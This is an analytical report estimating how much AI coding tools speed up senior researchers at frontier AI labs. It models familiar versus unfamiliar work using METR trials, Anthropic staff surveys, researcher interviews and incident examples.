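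METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for how strict they were, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They rejected AI-written changes for poor code quality, breaking other code and not fixing the problem.

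The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR does not see the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit and thinks better instructions could prevent many of them. In everyday use, the gap between people and AI can be smaller. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that real projects merged 57% of agents' changes meant to improve performance, compared with 65% of people's. Those agents' users may have discarded or corrected the worst attempts before submission.

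These results are out of date, since the newest model in the March 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. AI's failures had already become milder over the period the study covers. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes that would have failed the tests instead passed them and fell short only on code quality. Code quality then improved in Sonnet 4.5. AI has improved a lot since then, so failure rates on tasks like these are probably far lower today. In the model, lower failure rates turn a maintainer's slowdown into a modest gain, but a newcomer still gains more.

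### New to me or new to everyone

AI can't shorten every task that takes a long time. The newcomer in the model gains a lot because other people already know how to do the task, and AI has learned from what they wrote. For example, METR's contractors had to ask what DVC was (a tool for managing versions of data) and needed reminding what bootstrapping was (a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling data). AI could have answered both questions in seconds.

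People with years of experience on a project also run into things that are new to them. In the early-2025 trial, one programmer didn't know how to write a test for the part of the software that users see, and AI worked it out on the third request. Another asked how their own project tested a certain kind of change, and AI found a function for it that they hadn't known about.

Some knowledge is new to one person but familiar to a colleague who never published it. For example, a lab researcher might need to know why another team's training code skips certain data. AI can help if it can read the code and the messages where the team discussed the decision. If the reason exists only in a colleague's memory, the researcher has to ask them.

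When a task is new to everyone, AI has no existing answer to give. Suppose a research problem has the same times as the newcomer's task, 300 minutes without AI and 75 minutes of overhead with it, but AI fails 80% of the time. The speedup is then 0.95x, compared with the newcomer's 2.86x at a 10% failure rate. Reviewing AI's output may also take longer, because nobody knows what the right answer looks like and finding out may require an experiment.

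Some evidence suggests that AI does worse on such work. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether the situation was novel. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. None of their tasks had more than 8 of the 16 kinds, but they thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. However, the models they tested are old, novelty was only one item on the list, and success rates were rising about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones.

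Current models still have trouble with some open-ended research tasks. In METR's November 2026 tests, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments isn't an especially new task, which suggests that models struggle partly because the quality of some work is hard to check.

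A task can be new to everyone and still easy to check. Nobody knows beforehand how to make a training program run faster than ever, but timing each attempt shows whether it worked, so an AI can try many versions and easily discard the failures. Software can also check many answers in coding and mathematics, and developers have made large gains in both using reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. This method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is harder to define and may take months to confirm.

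A single experiment usually includes both work that is new to everyone and work that is new only to the researcher. A researcher testing an untried way to train a model may also have to convert data from an unfamiliar format and use a software library for the first time. AI can help with the data and the library even if it can't help with the central idea. A senior researcher's gain from AI on unfamiliar work therefore depends on how many hours go into things that other people already know how to do.

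## How familiar is the daily work of a senior lab researcher?

Senior lab researchers often work on things that are new to them, even after years in the field. Interviews with AI researchers, a staff survey at Anthropic and a former OpenAI engineer's account of the company give a fairly good idea of what this unfamiliar work is, but allow only rough guesses at how much of the week it takes up.

### The stages of AI research

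Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each for *Automation of AI R&D*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Three worked at large industry labs or had done so recently. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. The interviewees' work falls into four main stages.

| Stage | What it involves | An interviewee's example |
|---|---|---|
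| Forming hypotheses | Choosing a research direction and turning it into specific experiments | Planning an experiment whose two possible outcomes would support different hypotheses |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first version of the code, making it efficient and debugging it | Starting from a very simple baseline and gradually adding complexity |
| Running experiments | Scheduling jobs on a computing cluster and watching for failures | Keeping a large spreadsheet of planned training runs |
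| Analysing results | Working out whether the results support the hypothesis and why the system behaved as it did | Finding that one behaviour caused most of a model's errors on a subtask |

People move back and forth between these stages. Someone writing code to test a new kind of model might hit a bug, guess at the cause and run a small experiment to check the guess before the main experiment starts. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Most of the eight also talked about spending time discussing projects with colleagues and reading other people's work.

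The interviews describe the job in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. They are a poor guide to a lab researcher's daily work in late 2026, but they are useful for estimating uplift because a 2024 work week is closer to a week without AI than any week a survey could describe today. In 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* still used roughly the same stages, though it noted that the tasks involved in AI research could change.

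Six of the eight interviewees said that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important to a project, but these seem to take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time. The few figures they gave vary widely. One thought that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would take over 60% of their working time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. A third put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. These figures are guesses made during interviews, and nobody timed the work.

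Owen separates two kinds of coding that differ in how much they depend on knowing a project. A first version of an experiment is often new code, which one interviewee described writing from scratch and keeping as simple as possible. Making an existing system faster usually means changing a mature codebase, and someone who has worked on that codebase for years has a large advantage, as the maintainers did in METR's test of internal issues.

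Some of the work depends on knowledge that research papers leave out. One interviewee spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters, which a typical paper would not mention. Another worked out the design of AI chips in order to write faster code for them. Even experienced researchers may not have learned how to do either.

### How the job changes with experience

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how tasks at the company become more open-ended as people gain experience. New staff do tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. At the most senior levels they decide which problems are worth working on.

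These examples come from engineering, but Owen's interviews suggest something similar in research. Senior advisers tended to contribute the high-level plan, while their juniors contributed the detailed one. More senior interviewees also spent less time on engineering as they moved towards managing other researchers. But only two of the eight described their jobs as mainly management. The other six had some managerial duties but did most of their work themselves, so they are closer to the senior researchers this report is about.

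An open-ended task can still be familiar. Someone who has diagnosed dozens of failed training runs knows that type of problem well, even if each failure has a different cause. A senior researcher might often know how to approach a problem but have to look up how the particular system works. METR's early-2025 trial gives no clear prediction for this combination, because slowdowns were larger on familiar types of task but smaller on tasks that required reference material.

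### What lab staff use AI for

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, the company's AI model, reported by 55% of respondents, while 42% used it daily to understand existing code and 37% to build new features. High-level design and planning was one of the less common uses. People consistently said they kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation.

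If two in five people ask an AI to explain code every day, many of them are probably working in code they don't fully know. But the survey can't show how much of their time this takes. Someone might spend a minute asking about another team's code and the rest of the day on a familiar project. People also use AI where they expect it to help, so their AI use probably overrepresents unfamiliar work.

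Many staff reported doing work outside their specialties. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases built user interfaces, and researchers made data visualisations. One person relied on Claude for infrastructure problems because they weren't very familiar with Linux or Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Interviewees often delegated tasks that they knew little about but thought were fairly simple.

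In records of how Anthropic's teams used its coding agent, building interfaces and other front-end work was the main task in about 7.5% of sessions on both the alignment and safety team and the post-training team, which refines models after their initial training. On the pre-training team, 54.6% of sessions were for building new features, which often meant running extra experiments, a core part of that team's job. On these figures, researchers regularly used AI outside their specialties, but front-end work, the most visible example, was a small part of their use. The records don't show how well anyone knew the code in the other sessions.

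Some of this unfamiliar work is task substitution. Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, so that is about 16% of all their work. Counting it would make the job look less familiar than it was before AI.

Anthropic did not break down the survey results by seniority or length of service, which would be the most helpful comparison, but it does quote a few senior engineers. One used AI mainly when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned to judge through years of programming without it. Another said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions than before. If the first engineer is typical, senior staff might use AI mostly on familiar work. Interviewees differed, though. Some preferred to use Claude in areas they knew, where they could check its output,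 while others used it mainly for work at the edges of their expertise.

One engineer described a "cold start problem": they knew a lot about their team's code that Claude did not, and they did the work themselves rather than explain it all. Maintainers in METR's studies had the same kind of tacit context, so at least some people at a frontier lab know their own code well enough for it to affect whether they use AI.

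The sample has weaknesses too. About half the respondents answered an open invitation on internal messaging channels, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part, and the survey was not anonymous. The main results also combine engineers and researchers, whose jobs can differ a lot.

Repeating the survey today might be less useful for identifying unfamiliar tasks, because staff now use AI for nearly everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes Google as saying that it uses AI to some degree in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas. Some research staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI.

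### New colleagues and uneven code

A researcher who stays in the same job can also become less familiar with their surroundings as the company changes. Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. By the end of it, he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff.

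Senior researchers may well have been at OpenAI longer than average, but someone who joined in 2020 would still not know most of the code that 2,000 new colleagues had written since 2024. Other senior people were new. French-Owen mentions many engineers who came from Meta and a growing number of senior leaders hired from outside. A distinguished researcher who moves between labs keeps their general skill and knowledge of the field but has to learn a new codebase.

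OpenAI kept its code in one giant repository, written mostly in Python, with no company-wide style rules. It held both libraries by people with ten years at Google and throwaway notebooks by people who had just finished PhDs. Teams usually decided for themselves what to build, so the company ended up with duplicates. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. An employee who knew one of them well might still have to learn another to use a different team's code.

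This is very different from the mature, strictly run projects in METR's early-2025 trial. Some of these differences should make AI more useful at a lab, where researchers know less of the code by heart and can leave throwaway experiments unpolished. But untidy code with several competing libraries could confuse an AI. French-Owen did find OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, really good at finding its way around a large codebase, though he helped build it and may be biased.

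People at OpenAI also changed projects quickly. When the Codex team needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers before its launch, two arrived the next day. Nearly everyone in the company's leadership had been doing a drastically different job two or three years earlier. Researchers had a lot of freedom to pursue their own ideas, and the head of Codex thought of each of them as a kind of small-scale executive.

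It is unclear how far this applies to senior researchers in late 2026. French-Owen worked on products, and he warns that research ran on a different timescale from the rest of the company. His growth figures cover all staff, so research teams may have grown more slowly. He also contrasts OpenAI's readiness to change direction with Google's, and people at a slower-moving company would presumably have more time to get to know their projects.

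Since then, coding agents have weakened the link between working on a project and knowing its code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase in November 2026. Some people in the 2025 survey already found Claude's code harder to understand because they hadn't written it. In 2026, Anthropic quoted an employee who described days when everything broke and they realised they had no idea what they had been doing.

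A researcher who has directed an agent for six months may therefore know a project's history and aims well but know little about how its code works, whereas METR's programmers knew both. The researcher could still tell the agent which approaches had failed and what the results should look like, but might take as long as a newcomer to fix a bug by hand.

### Four kinds of work

To predict uplift, it helps to sort the job by familiarity instead of by research stage, because a single stage can include both familiar and unfamiliar work. Debugging, for example, might mean correcting a line the researcher wrote an hour ago, tracing a fault through another team's library, or finding out why a new training method doesn't work.

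| Kind of work | Examples | Evidence about its share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar code | Adjusting a training program that the researcher has worked on for months | No figure |
| Unfamiliar code and tools | Using another team's library, investigating a cluster fault, building an interface | No figure, but 42% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day to understand code |
| Experiments new to everyone | Testing an untried training method, explaining a result nobody expected | No figure |
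| Judgement, review and management | Choosing projects, checking work by colleagues or agents, advising junior staff | Planning took little dedicated time in 2024, and management grows with seniority |

Even the split between coding and everything else is uncertain. In a model of productivity at Anthropic, Kwa assumes, for the sake of the calculation, that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI sped it up. If that is right, and debugging takes 70% of coding time, as one of Owen's interviewees guessed, debugging alone would fill about a third of the week. Both numbers are rough, so the true share could easily be half or double that.

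The split between coding in familiar and unfamiliar code is even harder to estimate. Labs clearly have both. The growth and unevenness of OpenAI's codebase suggest that unfamiliar code was common there, while the engineer with the cold start problem shows that some staff knew their own team's code in detail. Senior researchers have had the most time to gain that knowledge, unless they have recently changed teams or companies.

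Researchers probably spend less time on experiments that are new to everyone than the word "research" suggests. One of Owen's interviewees spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, methods that reduce the computation language models need by having them compare fewer words with each other. Other people had already published the methods, so most of that month's work was new only to the interviewee's project. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that breakthrough ideas come years apart. The company uses this description to argue that AI can automate much of the work, but the description fits what Owen's interviewees said about their time.

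On the other hand, engineering at a frontier lab can be new to everyone. One interviewee gave the example of making systems run at extremely large scale. When a lab trains a model on more chips than anyone has used before, it runs into some faults that nobody has seen. French-Owen compares a big training run to building a giant distributed system, where people have to debug strange problems as they arise. Some of this work is also hard for current AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

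It can also be hard to separate the new part of an experiment from the routine coding around it. One of Owen's interviewees thought that anyone trying something for the first time should write the code themselves, because each decision they make helps them find the cause when something goes wrong later. Two interviewees raised this concern about AI taking over implementation, and they saw some of the coding that looks routine as part of the research.

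Judgement, review and management almost certainly take up more of the week now than in 2024. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of the code, and its staff were generating far more ideas than the company could pursue. Pistillo and colleagues collect company figures that point the same way. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work in which AI takes the lead rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In such work, AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise it and approve the results. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agents' work for every human workday.

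None of these figures measures researchers' hours, and a task that AI leads may need very little of anyone's time. But people still set the research direction and make decisions such as whether to go ahead with an expensive training run. As agents take over more of the coding, those decisions will make up a larger share of researchers' remaining work hours, even if researchers spend no longer on them than before. A timesheet from today would therefore overstate how much of the job was judgement before AI.

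Seniority has a similar effect on the mix, and it may also make the remaining coding less familiar, especially for those who code least. A researcher who spends four days a week planning, reviewing and advising has one day left for code that colleagues and agents change throughout the week.

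## What does the gradient predict for senior lab researchers?

If senior researchers spend 30% of their week on judgement, 30% on familiar work and 40% on unfamiliar work, evidence from 2025 suggests that AI would let them do the same work about 1.3 times as fast, which is a small gain. But the estimate relies on METR's trials of open-source programmers, whose jobs differ from a lab researcher's. Some of the differences make AI less useful at a lab, and others make it more useful.

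Becker and colleagues warn against generalising too far from the early-2025 trial, which doesn't show, for example, that AI would also slow down people with far more practice. They expected that more reliable AI, more skilful instructions or extra training on a project's own code could speed up the same people on the same projects. Frontier labs are well placed to get all of these.

The trial also covered only part of the programmers' work. METR asked them to split tasks longer than two hours into smaller ones. The tasks did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs, both of which senior researchers do a lot.

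In an online discussion of the trial, one commenter doubted that it was good evidence about labs, citing French-Owen's account of OpenAI. The codebase there was large, as in the trial, but people didn't know all of it well and had no uniform style rules. The commenter also argued that averages can mislead, because a big speedup for a few very productive researchers could matter more than a slowdown for everyone else. This argument concerns a lab's overall progress rather than a typical senior researcher, and if the most productive people gained least, the average would overstate the benefit to the lab.

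### Reasons to expect a small gain

Senior researchers' skill reduces the time AI can save them only on tasks they already do quickly. General ability seems to matter less. He et al. found no sign that AI helped senior engineers less than junior ones. In *Unpacking METR's findings*, an Engineering Enablement podcast interview, Quentin Anthony, who took part in METR's trial, attributes its results to how people use AI and how well it suits the task, not to the developers' ability.

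Tacit context is a better reason to expect a small gain. Senior researchers know which experiments failed last year and which results their colleagues distrust, and an AI may know neither. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though missing context is only one possible reason.

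Researchers can write some of this context down for every agent to read. If the notes take three hours to write and save 15 minutes on each later task, researchers recover that time after 12 tasks. Writing notes therefore makes sense for a project lasting months, but not for a quick fix. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, as one programmer in METR's trial found.

Labs also keep many of their methods secret, so public training data doesn't include them. Anthony found the models of 2025 bad at writing GPU kernels, small programs that run directly on AI chips, and blamed a lack of examples in their training data. But the models did much better when he showed them a similar kernel first. He says Nvidia has good in-house models for hardware work, partly because it didn't want to share its hardware code. A frontier lab has its own code and the means to train a model on it, so secrecy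 may be less of an obstacle there than at most companies.

Errors in large training runs can be extremely expensive. Suppose AI saves a researcher five hours on a change but adds a 1% chance of ruining a run, and a ruined run costs as much as 1,000 hours of the researcher's time. The expected loss is ten hours, twice the saving. Researchers should check such changes carefully or make them by hand.

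Most research code never gets near a large run, however. According to French-Owen's account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), most ideas at OpenAI start as small experiments, and only promising ones go into a bigger run. Mistakes in small experiments are usually easy to fix. AI can also catch some serious mistakes. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every code change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website, though those bugs were in a product rather than in research code.

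Finally, researchers try ideas that are new to everyone. That novelty limits AI less once someone has turned the idea into a precise experiment. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but that it still has large gaps in choosing goals.

Its evidence includes a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the test gives instant feedback, which is missing from much research.

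### Reasons to expect a large gain

Even a narrow research project can take people outside their specialty. Anthony's work in the trial ranged from kernels to documentation, and few people are equally good at all of it.

But researchers at a lab can also ask a colleague for help. One Anthropic employee says people used to do each other small favours, such as getting a script to run, and now ask Claude instead. The benefit of AI then depends on how much the colleague would have helped. The illustrative newcomer in the earlier model took 300 minutes alone and gained 2.86x from AI that failed a tenth of the time. If a colleague's help had cut the task to 120 minutes, AI would bring the average down to 87 minutes, a speedup of only 1.38x. It would also save the colleague's time, which matters to the lab but doesn't count towards the researcher's own uplift.

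In a large shared codebase, everyone is a newcomer to most of the code. An AI that can search all of it should be very useful there, but AI also has trouble with large codebases. Becker and colleagues list size and complexity among the likely causes of the slowdown. One programmer in the trial had to find and remove strange changes that AI had made elsewhere in the code. So a researcher might know less of a lab's code than METR's programmers knew of theirs and still gain little, if AI has trouble with that code too. This was a bigger problem for the models of early 2025 than it is for current ones.

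Lab staff also tend to have spent less time on their projects. The programmers in the trial had worked on theirs for five years on average, whereas most of OpenAI's staff in mid-2025 had been at the company for about a year or less. But people can learn the code they use every day within weeks, so how often they switch projects matters more. If a new codebase takes a month to learn, someone who switches once a year is a newcomer for a twelfth of the time, and someone who switches every three months is a newcomer for a third of it.

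Experimental code often doesn't need the tests and documentation that AI left out in METR's studies. But bugs in experiments can be hard to notice. If test questions end up in a model's training data, for example, the experiment runs without errors and the results look excellent. A researcher who believes them could waste a month on a bad idea. People make such mistakes without AI too, but they may be less likely to spot them in code they didn't write.

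People at AI labs are probably also unusually good at using AI. Willison suspects that getting a big productivity boost from AI takes much more practice than most people expect, and notes that one of the trial's top performers was also among the most experienced with Cursor. METR's later correction weakens that example, because it brought the average gain among practised users to about zero. Coding agents are now also widely used outside labs, so lab staff may have less of an advantage than they did in 2025.

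### A model trainer in METR's trial

Anthony's job is close to that of a senior lab researcher. He leads model training at Zyphra, a company that builds its own AI models, and still writes code. In the trial he worked on a codebase he already knew well, GPT-NeoX, which is used to train large language models. He considered the tasks perfectly representative of his daily work.

His tasks took 38% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.6x, the largest among the 16 participants. So at least one expert seems to have gained a lot on a familiar project, even with early-2025 tools.

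But results for one person are very noisy, because each participant completed only about 15 tasks. Another participant wrote in the discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that their own result could be anywhere from taking 200% longer with AI to taking 40% less time. Even if AI had slowed everyone down by the same 19%, the width of the trial's main confidence interval suggests a roughly one in four chance that someone would have appeared to do as well as Anthony.

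Anthony reports that AI often got documentation, unit tests (which check small pieces of code) and refactoring (which tidies code without changing what it does) right on the first attempt. It did badly on kernels and on code that splits a training run across many chips. He was an expert in all of this, so familiarity can't explain the difference. He thinks AI helps most with tasks that are common in its training data. If so, senior researchers could gain a lot on routine parts of their own projects and very little on unusual work, however well they know it.

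Knowing the project also made him better at using AI. He told Engineering Enablement that he could tell when an AI was getting nowhere because he knew what good code looked like in GPT-NeoX, so he could recognise code that was bloated or would conflict with other parts of the project. He also recommends giving up on AI after 10 to 15 minutes without progress. He had used AI heavily since about 2021 or 2022, and it had slowed him down at first.

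The earlier model shows why a time limit could matter so much. With 40 minutes of overhead on a one-hour task and a 50% chance of failure, the illustrative maintainer had a speedup of 0.86x. If the maintainer stopped using AI after ten minutes and it still succeeded half the time, the task would take 40 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.5x. A strict limit would probably make AI fail more often, but the maintainer would still save time on average as long as it failed less than 83% of the time.

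This makes the 19% slowdown look less inevitable for experts. People who know when to stop using AI can avoid most of the loss on familiar work and keep the gains on tasks that suit it. Anthony's list of AI's weaknesses is also out of date, since Claude has become far better at speeding up training code.

### A training crash and 800 fixes

Two incidents at Anthropic suggest that the gain on unfamiliar work can be much larger than 3x. In the first, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster but little other information. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days, which makes Claude 8 to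 12 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days.

The crash is evidence against the idea that AI is of little use where mistakes have serious consequences. Claude worked on a major problem in training infrastructure, and finding the cause two days sooner was probably worth far more than the engineer's time. But the problem suited AI, because each test gave a clear result and the work mostly required patience.

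Anthropic chose this incident as an example, so it is probably better than average. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, the category that includes the crash. If each such task takes 20 hours by hand, Claude spends two hours on it, and the engineer does it by hand from scratch whenever Claude fails, the average is 2 + (0.24 × 20) = 6.8 hours, a speedup of 2.9x instead of 10x. This may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic doesn't count a session as successful if the user had to correct Claude, and many of those sessions were probably still useful.

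How much this adds to a researcher's overall uplift depends on how often such problems occur. Someone who faced one every four weeks would save about 13 of 160 working hours on average, an uplift of 1.09x.

In the second case, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other software uses its models. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years. That is about ten hours per fix, which is plausible for someone learning unfamiliar code each time. Anthropic says fixing other people's bugs is slow because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in their heads.

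People who already knew the code would have been much faster. If they were 5 to 18 times as fast, like the maintainers in METR's small test, the fixes would have taken them about 3 to 10 months of work in total. This suggests that much of the estimated four years would go into learning the code.

The engineer's estimate is also weak evidence of value uplift. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, which makes them a clear case of task substitution. If overseeing them took the engineer all of April, the speed uplift for that month would be 48x. But if the company would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these errors, fixing them was worth less than four years of an engineer's normal work. The fixes were also product repairs, and a senior researcher might do very little of that kind of work.

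### The prediction for a mixed week

This example assumes a 40-hour week before AI, with 12 hours of judgement, 12 of familiar work and 16 of unfamiliar work. AI leaves the time spent on judgement unchanged, makes familiar work take 19% longer, as in the early-2025 trial, and makes unfamiliar work 3 times as fast. The threefold speedup is also an assumption, but it is close to the results for the illustrative newcomer and for Anthropic's most open-ended tasks.

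With AI, the same work takes 12 + 14.3 + 5.3 = 31.6 hours, an uplift of 1.27x. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Week before AI | Time for the same work with AI | Uplift on the same work | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours of judgement, 12 familiar (19% slower), 16 unfamiliar | 31.6 hours | 1.27x | 1.47x |
| The same week, but AI saves 18% of the time on familiar work | 27.2 hours | 1.47x | 1.65x |
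| 12 hours of judgement, 24 familiar (19% slower), 4 unfamiliar | 41.9 hours | 0.95x | 1.01x |

The last column allows for task substitution. It assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time on each kind of work, and that the three kinds combine much as the documents and code changes did in the earlier example. For the first week, value uplift is then (1 ÷ 1.19)^0.3 × 3^0.4 = 1.47x.

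The second row uses the time saving that the late-2025 follow-up found for returning programmers, which METR thinks is probably too low. With the 6% saving that TFD found across all participants, the uplift on the same work would be 1.40x. A researcher who followed Anthony's advice and neither lost nor saved time on familiar work would get 1.36x.

In the third row, unfamiliar work falls from 40% of the week to 10%, familiar work fills the freed time, and the gain disappears. So the split between familiar and unfamiliar work matters at least as much as whether AI speeds up or slows down familiar work.

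In the first week, AI can't double the speed of the same work just by getting better at unfamiliar tasks. Even if those tasks took no time, judgement and familiar work would still take 26.3 hours, which limits the uplift to 1.52x. If all the researcher's coding were unfamiliar, a threefold speedup on it would give 1.9x on the same work and 2.2x in value. A large gain therefore requires a week with very little familiar work, or AI that also helps with familiar work.

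AI probably helps with familiar work now. In METR's November 2026 pilot, a newer model made people 1.8x as fast as an older one did. If newer models have sped up both kinds of coding by that much since the 2025 trials, the first week's uplift rises to 1.75x on the same work and 2.2x in value. That would turn a small gain into a large one without any change in how researchers spend their time. One pilot on one task is weak evidence, but even its older model was better than those in the trials, so the total improvement since then could well be more than 1.8x.

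Judgement sets a firmer limit. If AI doesn't speed up 12 of the 40 hours of work, the same week's work will always take at least 12 hours, so the uplift can't exceed 40 ÷ 12 = 3.3x however fast everything else becomes. Value uplift could go higher if, as in Kwa's model, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. By the table's rule, it would pass 3.3x once all the coding was about 5.6 times as fast.

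*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates, very uncertainly, that AI has increased the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. A researcher with this illustrative week would need to do all their coding about 27 times as fast to get a tenfold value uplift. A tenfold gain is easier to explain if AI also speeds up judgement, or if judgement takes up much less than 30% of the week.

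## How much do lab staff say they gain?

Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 50% from AI in August 2025 and a median uplift of about 4x in March 2026. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, and the second figure probably overstates how much more valuable the work became.

Among the earlier surveys of this kind that METR listed in 2026, the only ones from an AI company were Anthropic's. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent work for every human workday measures how much staff use agents, not how much they gain.

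### Anthropic's surveys

| Date | Who answered | AI model | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 1.5x on average |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 people | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Early 2026 | 16 people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 people on research teams | Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4x |

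In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work and being 50% more productive because of it. About one in seven reported a gain of more than 100%. They recalled using Claude in 28% of their work twelve months earlier, for a gain of 20%.

If those shares refer to working time, and Claude didn't help with the rest, the uplift on Claude-assisted work was about 1.7x in 2024 and 1.85x in 2025. Most of the reported improvement would then have come from using Claude for more of the work. One engineer said they first had Claude write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not Python, which they did know, and later used it for everything. If AI helps less with familiar work, this wider use could have hidden some of the benefit of better models.

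On the same assumptions, the overall uplift falls from 1.5x to 1.2x if we leave out the 27% of Claude-assisted work that staff would not otherwise have done. That work was presumably worth something, so the gain in the value of their output was probably between 1.2x and 1.5x. This fits the small-gain prediction, but the estimate is for the models of mid-2025.

The average also combines very different experiences. Some people said they spent much more time on the kinds of task they used Claude for, because they had to clean up its code or because they kept going with problems they would once have abandoned. Reported gains were smallest for design and planning. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were better at judging where AI would help than how much, so this ranking of tasks may be more reliable than the 50% figure.

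The next two surveys appeared in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. The forum post *wunan's Shortform* quotes the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk's summary of the Opus 4.5 card, which gives a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for "power users". Wijk suspected that the answers were inflated. Heavy users of a tool probably also gain more from it than their colleagues do.

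Answers in the Opus 4.6 survey ranged from 1.3x to 8x, according to a comment on Redwood Research's post about the 4x figure. With only 16 people, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 8x, excluding that answer would lower the mean from 2.5x to about 2.2x.

METR (2026) criticised an internal staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed response options. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants in a document that is not public.

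### The 4x poll

The March 2026 poll is the largest of Anthropic's surveys to focus on research teams. Anthropic asked people how much output they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway.

Anthropic wrote in its April system card for Mythos Preview that the answers varied widely and had a geometric mean of about 4x. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average. Anthropic's later article gives a median of about 4x, so a handful of extreme answers can't explain the figure.

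The wording excludes projects that people took on only because AI reduced the effort they required, but it doesn't exclude extra tasks within a project. A researcher testing a training method might make four times as many charts and repeat each experiment four times, quadrupling their output. If they reach the same conclusion as before, the value of their work increases by much less.

The reported median doubled between the Opus 4.6 survey and this one. The samples differed, so this is weak evidence that the newer model doubled anyone's productivity. A large improvement on well-defined work is still plausible, given the 1.8x speed-up over Opus 4.6 in METR's November 2026 pilot.

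Anthropic gave no new survey figure in the parts of two later system cards that cover the acceleration of its research, so the 4x figure describes a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that AI helped substantially on specific, well-scoped tasks and that the acceleration was mainly in engineering execution, not research judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, refers to internal measures in an August risk report, but Anthropic removed many of them from the public version.

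### Senior and junior staff

Anthropic's article and the Mythos Preview card don't break down the 4x figure by seniority, and the account of the August 2025 survey doesn't break down its results that way either. If fewer than half of the people in the March poll were senior, the median could be 4x whether the senior researchers had all answered 2x or all answered 6x.

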